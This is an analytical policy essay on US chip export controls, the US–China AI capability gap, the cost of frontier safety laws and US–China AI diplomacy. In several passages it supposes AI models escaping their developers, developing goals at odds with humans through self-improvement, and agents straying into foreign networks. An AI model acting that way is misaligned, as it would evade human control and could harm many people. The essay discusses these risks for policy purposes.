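China's share looks smaller when measured by chip ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies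 are required to identify their customers.

Researchers can use satellite pictures to check individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

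Chinese developers complain of the same shortage. In congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith cited public statements by leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to research while his team used most of its own to serve customers. DeepSeek admitted in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had less training compute. Companies have some reason to exaggerate, since they want Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips, but they also risk losing customers by saying their models are behind.

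The controls caused only part of the chip shortage. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls, although a chip shortage can itself reduce revenue. Beijing has also discouraged or blocked purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license.

In late 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports strict controls, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported to China. The United States would gain less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. In a separate study, the institute found that unrestricted sales of the H200 would reduce the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending partly on Chinese demand. These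 figures are best read as an upper limit on how much computing power the controls withhold, because they assume that the Chinese government would let its companies buy the chips.

### Why Huawei cannot fill the gap

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI's report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* Huawei's best chip does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output will be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

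Manufacturing is part of the problem. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, cannot buy the best lithography machines. Its leading process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to.

SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies it makes. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to have one. A standard approximation is:

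share of working dies = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

The dies in Huawei's flagship chips shrank from roughly 665 square millimetres in 2025 to roughly 400 in 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies so that more of them would work, which left each chip with less silicon to compute with. If a factory averaged 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones.

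Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. China makes enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and the remaining third or so depend on the stockpile and smuggling. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

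The memory rule therefore looks like one of the more effective controls, but the stockpile delayed its effects by nearly two years. We can learn little about how well it works from the models that Chinese developers released in 2025 and early 2026.

### The gap between the best models

The most detailed public comparison comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

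CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It then applied a statistical method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted the method to results from 35 models to place American and Chinese models on one scale, then used that scale to work out how long ago American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

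The gap varied a lot by subject:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

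DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known tests where both models scored close to perfect. It did much worse on the puzzles and PortBench, whose tasks are not public, so developers have less chance to train for them. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800. CAISI says 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

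CAISI is part of the department that runs the chip controls, which is a reason to compare its figure with others. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek put its own model three to six months behind the frontier, and also cites estimates of about seven months. In January 2026, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, showed that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In November 2026, Wang put the gap at six to nine months.

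All these figures compare released models. American laboratories keep some of their strongest models in-house or limit them to selected partners, so the gap is probably wider when unreleased models are included. Despite the shortage, China still has more than one serious developer. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model CAISI had seen at the time of its release in November 2025, and by the following spring models from Moonshot and Zhipu performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 on most public benchmarks.

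### How a shortage of chips becomes a delay

DeepSeek provides the most direct evidence that worse chips delay models. It tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

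A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long the delay should be across the industry. Suppose the computing used for frontier training grows by a factor g each year, and a rival has 1/k as much as the leader. The rival reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = k. Taking logarithms:

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

If the leader has five times as much computing power as its rival and training compute grows fourfold a year, the rival is ln(5) / ln(4) ≈ 1.16 years behind, or about 14 months.

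Fourfold annual growth is close to the historical rate for the largest training runs. Slower growth makes the delay longer, because the rival needs more time to multiply its computing by k. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in the capacity of chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year. Training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever, so these lower rates may become more relevant.

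| Leader's advantage (k) | g = 4 | g = 3.3 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 months | 16 months | 21 months |
| 7 | 17 months | 20 months | 25 months |
| 9 | 19 months | 22 months | 29 months |

Every figure in the table is well above the measured gap of six to nine months. The most obvious factor the table leaves out is better algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much computing each year. If Chinese developers get the same improvements at the same time, the effective growth rate is 4 × 2.8, or 11.2, and a fivefold disadvantage puts them only ln(5) / ln(11.2) years behind, or eight months, which matches CAISI's estimate.

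The close match is partly luck. The inputs are uncertain, a ninefold computing disadvantage would give a gap of 11 months, and American laboratories keep many of their best methods secret. Still, the calculation suggests that a large computing disadvantage should produce a gap of several months when research spreads quickly, so a small gap is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

Chinese developers can also copy stronger models through distillation, which means training their own models on the stronger models' outputs. This gives them some of the benefit of another company's training run for much less computing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation could shorten the delay considerably, but it works only after a better model exists to copy.

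The formula also treats each country as one developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing probably goes to users other than frontier labs. With national shares of 72 and 10 percent, if the largest American laboratory had a tenth of its country's computing and Beijing gave one Chinese developer half of China's, the American laboratory would have 7.2 percent and the Chinese one 5 percent. The delay would shrink to about three months, before counting any gains from algorithms. Parrack treats this kind of pooling as a serious objection to relying on America's national advantage. Beijing would have to take chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and others, and make different kinds of chips in different places work together.

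### Domestic chips and efficient models

Critics argue that the controls have created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Chinese-made chips made up more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Figures from the research firm IDC, cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), show that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up 86 percent from a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

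Some forecasters expect this growth to free China from foreign chips soon. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* predicts that China will no longer need foreign AI processors by 2027 or 2028, or foreign advanced memory by 2028. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive had already said Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. DeepSeek plans a large order of Huawei chips for a data centre of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

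Huawei is growing, but its revenue and market share are poor measures of whether China has enough computing power. Huawei can gain share easily when the American government bans its main competitor's best products, and it can charge high prices because chips are scarce. Even under a very optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. DeepSeek's new site may not start partial operations until late 2027 or early 2028.

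It is also unclear how much of the investment the controls caused. China was subsidizing its chip industry years before 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to change China's drive to replace American technology. If relaxing the controls does not slow that drive, the controls probably aren't its main cause. They very likely did bring Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, and those customers' bug reports may help Huawei more than the revenue from them.

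Critics also argue that scarcity made Chinese developers efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the restrictions to a wave of open models that need less computing, and to Chinese chips that have begun to run popular models and train some new ones. CAISI's results support part of this. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, though the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

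Efficient methods do not make up for a shortage of chips, however, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and an American laboratory can use them on several times as many chips. DeepSeek also trained its V3 model on capable hardware, the H800, which is about as fast as the H100.

### No comparison without controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to chips after 2022. The first broad controls came less than two months before ChatGPT, so almost all the competition to build frontier chatbots has taken place under them, with no earlier period for comparison. American companies were also ahead already in 2022, had more capital, and could attract researchers from around the world, including China.

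The effects of the controls have also been uneven over time, because Nvidia could legally sell China near-equivalents of its best chips until late 2023, and smuggled and rented chips replaced some of the lost supply afterwards. Chinese AI has stayed about seven months behind American AI since 2023. This could mean that the controls do little, that they have stopped China from catching up, or that gaps in them have limited their effect.

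Different priorities may also explain some of the lag. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and do not aim for artificial general intelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress both to this policy and to constraints on the industry. These two causes are hard to separate, because a company that cannot compete on the largest models has good reason to focus on smaller ones whatever the policy.

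The controls have most plausibly set Chinese developers back some months at the frontier, though they probably don't explain the whole gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns against declaring them a success or a failure too early, since training a single frontier model may take millions of chips by 2030 if present trends continue. China would then need far more chips just to keep its current position.

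### Training models and running them

A developer trains a model once but needs computing power every time someone uses it. The same chips often have to do both jobs, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides leading developers' computing power among research, training and inference (running finished models). Better algorithms and copying can shorten a delay in training, but they help less with serving users, because a country with one-seventh of the computing power can run only about one-seventh as many copies of the same model at once.

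This limit matters more as people move from chatbots to agents, which may work for hours on one task. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1.4 percent as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026, and roughly 0.5 percent as much computing power. That makes it somewhat better placed to run models than to train them, though 1.4 percent is still very little. Nvidia's newest systems are also getting better at running agents, and China cannot legally buy the best of them. Worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

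The controls do much less to limit the use of Chinese models abroad. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4's weights and run them on Nvidia chips in the United States, and CAISI tested the model on rented H200s and B200s. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models still processed most of their text on Western hardware. An open model can therefore have far more users than its developer could serve, but the companies that host it may keep most of the revenue.

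Parrack argues that an advantage in running models will increasingly become an advantage in building them, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and more AI systems as researchers at once. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise suggests that the gap may be widening as American companies use AI to develop their next models. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so a chip shortage that has so far set China back by months could set it back further, even if its share of the world's computing power stays the same.

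## Whether competition with China justifies lighter safety rules

American officials use competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Trump gives it as a reason to override state AI laws. Howard Lutnick gives it as a reason to sell chips to China, and Brian Mast as a reason to withhold them.

In September 2026 Trump also cited competition with China to reject a general slowdown. Dario Amodei had said that the industry should put the brakes on AI development so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two weeks later he said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

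As a case for lighter safety rules, the argument needs three premises:

1. Safety duties slow American developers noticeably.
2. The delay lets China catch up.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks that the duties reduce.

### What compliance costs

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute has published some of the few estimates of the work needed to comply with frontier AI laws. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that New York's RAISE Act would take each developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart got these figures by asking several language models to read the bill, which is a rough method. That version of the bill still required audits and banned unreasonably risky releases, so the figures are probably too high for the final law. They should be a fair guide to California's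 SB 53, since the two laws have "identical scopes" according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

At $1,000 an hour, a high rate even for an outside lawyer, Rinehart's highest figure comes to $2.8 million in the first year. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the smallest of them would spend less than 0.6 percent of its revenue on compliance. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would spend about $6 million on compliance in that time, or 0.06 percent as much.

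The Commerce Department also estimated a low burden for its abandoned reporting rule, about 333 hours a year for each company if 15 had to report. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department its figure was much too low. One executive thought a company might pay up to $815,500 a year, which is still less than 0.2 percent of $500 million.

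Some AI rules are expensive. Economists working for California expected the state's privacy rules on automated decisions to cost businesses $835 million in the first year. But those rules could apply to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses, while the frontier laws apply to only a few very rich ones.

Critics have a better argument about time and attention. The people who can assess a model for catastrophic risk are scarce, and a company that fears a lawsuit may wait much longer than the law requires. Rinehart also objected that New York's bill duplicated work, because a model that had passed an audit would still have had to meet a separate test of reasonableness.

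But SB 53 has no waiting period, and most large developers already published similar documents. Export controls on Anthropic's two models caused the longest known federal interruption of a frontier model's use in 2026. The controls lasted 18 days and were a national security measure, so a light-touch safety policy would not have prevented them.

### Fifty sets of rules

Complying with many different state laws costs a company more than complying with any one of them. The law firm Wiley complains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York has created "another unique state standard", because its deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's.

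In the worst case, all 50 states would pass laws whose requirements don't overlap. If complying with each law took 2,810 hours, a developer would need 140,500 hours in the first year, or about 70 full-time employees. At $1,000 an hour, that is $140 million, more than a quarter of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. That would be a serious burden for that company, but not for one with $20 billion in revenue.

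The existing state laws are so similar that most of the work of complying with one also counts toward complying with the others. The extra cost of complying with another state's law depends on how much it differs from the existing ones.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports a single federal law, not lighter rules. A strict federal statute that displaced state laws would end the patchwork just as well as the 2025 moratorium would have.

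### How much of the lead a delay would use up

David Sacks warned in June 2026 that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Most published measurements of the lead are similar.

Delaying a release is different from slowing research. Suppose the government made developers wait 30 days before releasing each model. If they kept working on their next models in the meantime, each model would come out a month late, but the delays would not add up. An eight-month lead over China in released models would shrink to seven months and stay there. Developers could also keep using their new models internally, so their lead in research might hardly change.

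A rule that slowed research would reduce the American lead more, because the loss would grow every year. The table starts with a lead of eight months and is based on the assumption that Chinese developers keep advancing at their present pace, which is the same as the American pace.

| Slowdown in American progress | Lead lost each year | How long the eight-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 13 years |
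| 10% | 1.2 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 year 4 months |

Duties that cost less than 1 percent of a company's revenue are unlikely to slow its research by even 5 percent. The table also overstates the danger, because Chinese developers learn from American models and papers and would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to a large slowdown that China did not join, and the bottom rows of the table support this objection. But the laboratory leaders backed a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The objection therefore applies to an American slowdown without China, but not to SB 53, which barely slows anyone down.

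Selling chips to China could easily shorten the American lead by more than a 30-day test would. If a rival with one-fifth of the computing power is about eight months behind, then at the same growth rates a rival with one-seventh would be about 9.7 months behind. Chip sales that narrowed the American advantage from 7:1 to 5:1 would therefore shorten the lead by about 1.7 months.

Trump's claim that the United States is leading "by a lot" also weakens the case for lighter rules. A country with a large lead could spend a month on testing and still be ahead. If the lead is too small for that, the administration should not have approved large sales of AI chips to China.

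### A Chinese lead or an American accident

One reason to fear a Chinese lead more than an American accident is that an authoritarian government could use the best models to break into foreign networks, watch its own citizens more closely and build better weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead might also become permanent if AI speeds up AI research, since the country in front would then pull further ahead. And American safety rules do not apply in China, so if China built the most dangerous models, a careful American industry could do little to stop one of them from escaping.

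Opponents of lighter rules argue that a model that escapes its developer is just as dangerous when the developer is American, and that an engineered pathogen would spread in both countries. They accept that Chinese leadership in AI would be bad for the United States, but China already leads in batteries and several other important technologies, and the United States would have some time to respond. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would be much harder to recover from.

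Both sides usually compare the wrong things, though. A safety duty does not make the country choose between a Chinese lead and a catastrophe. It makes one of them slightly more likely and the other slightly less likely. Lighter rules make sense on these grounds only if

p × L > q × C

where p is how much the duties raise the probability of a Chinese lead, L is how bad that lead would be, q is how much the duties lower the probability of a catastrophe, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be.

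Suppose a strict licensing system raised the probability of a Chinese lead by 5 percentage points and lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 1 point. Lighter rules would then be better if a Chinese lead were more than one-fifth as bad as the catastrophe. Many people in Washington would accept that it is, and this is a respectable reason to oppose such a system. If safety duties instead raised the probability of a Chinese lead by only 0.1 points and still lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 1 point, lighter rules would be better only if a Chinese lead were more than ten times as bad as the catastrophe.

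Nobody has measured p or q. Both are probably small for current state laws, which neither delay model releases nor let officials block them. Competition with China is therefore a poor argument against SB 53 but a better one against a slow licensing system. A strict rule that works quickly, such as a power to stop a model in an emergency, would reduce the US lead only slightly because officials would rarely use it.

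### Four views on rules and chips

Lutnick and Sacks want light safety rules and fairly open chip sales to China. Lutnick hoped the sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Unless the sales make China dependent on American chips, the government is sparing American companies a small burden while supplying their Chinese rivals with chips, which are what those rivals most lack.

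Vice President JD Vance called for both light rules and tight controls in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and promised to "close pathways to adversaries" seeking dangerous AI capabilities. Bessent takes a similar position. He wants American laboratories to stay ahead and "proper chip restrictions" in place, although he also expected the United States to bring up pre-release checks on advanced models in its talks with China. Combining light rules with tight controls is a more consistent way to compete with China, but it does nothing about accidents in American laboratories.

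Amodei supports both strong safety rules and tight chip export controls. In June 2025 he called the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument", and in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Senator Josh Hawley has gone further on both, with bills that would require federal approval of advanced models and cut technological ties with China. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would gain from a shortage of chips at its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check his arguments but not to dismiss them.

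Some critics think the controls themselves feed a race and make an agreement harder. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo put the conclusion in the title of their 2025 article, *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, makes a narrower point. He takes Anthropic's warning about loss of control seriously but does not want it used as cover for "escalating rivalry with Beijing". There is some evidence that Beijing sees American motives this way. Chinese officials have dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and regard calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

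### Whether a lead buys time for safety

People who want to stay ahead of China often say that a lead also helps safety. Trump said in September that winning would help address the risks. A developer eight months ahead can spend two months testing a model and still be six months ahead, but a developer with a two-week lead would fall behind if it did the same.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus s wins. The more capable team's advantage in capability is Δ.

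A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ. The follower expects to get s − Δ from doing so and (1 − e) × s from letting the leader win. The leader can raise its safety until these are equal:

s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, so s = Δ / e

If the leader's advantage (Δ) is larger than the enmity between rivals (e), the leader can be completely safe. With an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls raise its advantage to 0.4 and nothing else changes, safety rises to 0.8. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5, lower than the 0.6 it would choose without controls.

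The model simplifies how countries behave, and nobody knows how to measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. It is still useful because it shows how supporters of chip controls and critics who fear a race can both be partly right. The controls help if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase hostility.

In practice, several US companies share the lead over China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually much closer to each other than to DeepSeek. If Anthropic spent two extra months on testing, it would stay ahead of China but could fall behind OpenAI. In the model, an advantage of 0.05 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of only 0.1. No law requires a developer to use any of the lead for safety, and domestic competition gives it a good reason not to.

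Sacks answered that laboratories that want to slow down should do so and stop asking for anything in return. That is unfair because the danger also comes from other companies' models. Amodei could halt Anthropic tomorrow without making anyone else more careful, and antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to delay releases.

A rule that applied to all American developers would solve this problem. If each had to spend 30 days on testing, none would fall behind another by doing so, and the country would use a month of its lead over China on safety. So the claim that a lead gives developers time for safety is a better argument for safety requirements than against them.

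### China's own rules

Chinese developers also face rules, which weakens the argument that competition with China justifies lighter safety rules in the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. That is a firmer check before release than any American law imposes, although much of it concerns political content.

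Beijing has recently paid more attention to loss of control. China's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", as Thorbecke notes. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

About two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The essay warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

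The essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese developers do not appear to be holding back. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

These moves weaken the claim that American safety rules would burden only American companies, but they do not show that China would match an American slowdown. Announced legislation may not become law, and foreigners would find it hard to check how strictly Beijing enforced such a law against its own leading companies.

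### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing, both governments showed interest in AI guardrails. The Wire China said American media had reported that the planned topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

At the September summit in Washington, the two countries set up the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' wording, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same except for the name of the technology. On 26 September, while both governments were publicizing the agreement, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI, adding,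 "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The two governments have not publicly said who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what either side should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's worry that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, an American AI agent that accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network would look a lot like an American cyberattack. It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place.

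On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and Trump said they would have "joint guardrails". According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. The agreement resembles the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

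The Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still agreed to the military statement. This is some evidence against the claim that chip controls prevent agreement. However, the statement required no concessions from either government. A limit on training runs would be much harder to agree on, because each side would have to let the other check its data centres.

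Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The United States could share news of AI accidents without losing much of its lead, and Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. But American officials can warn Beijing only about incidents they know of, and no federal law yet requires developers to report them.
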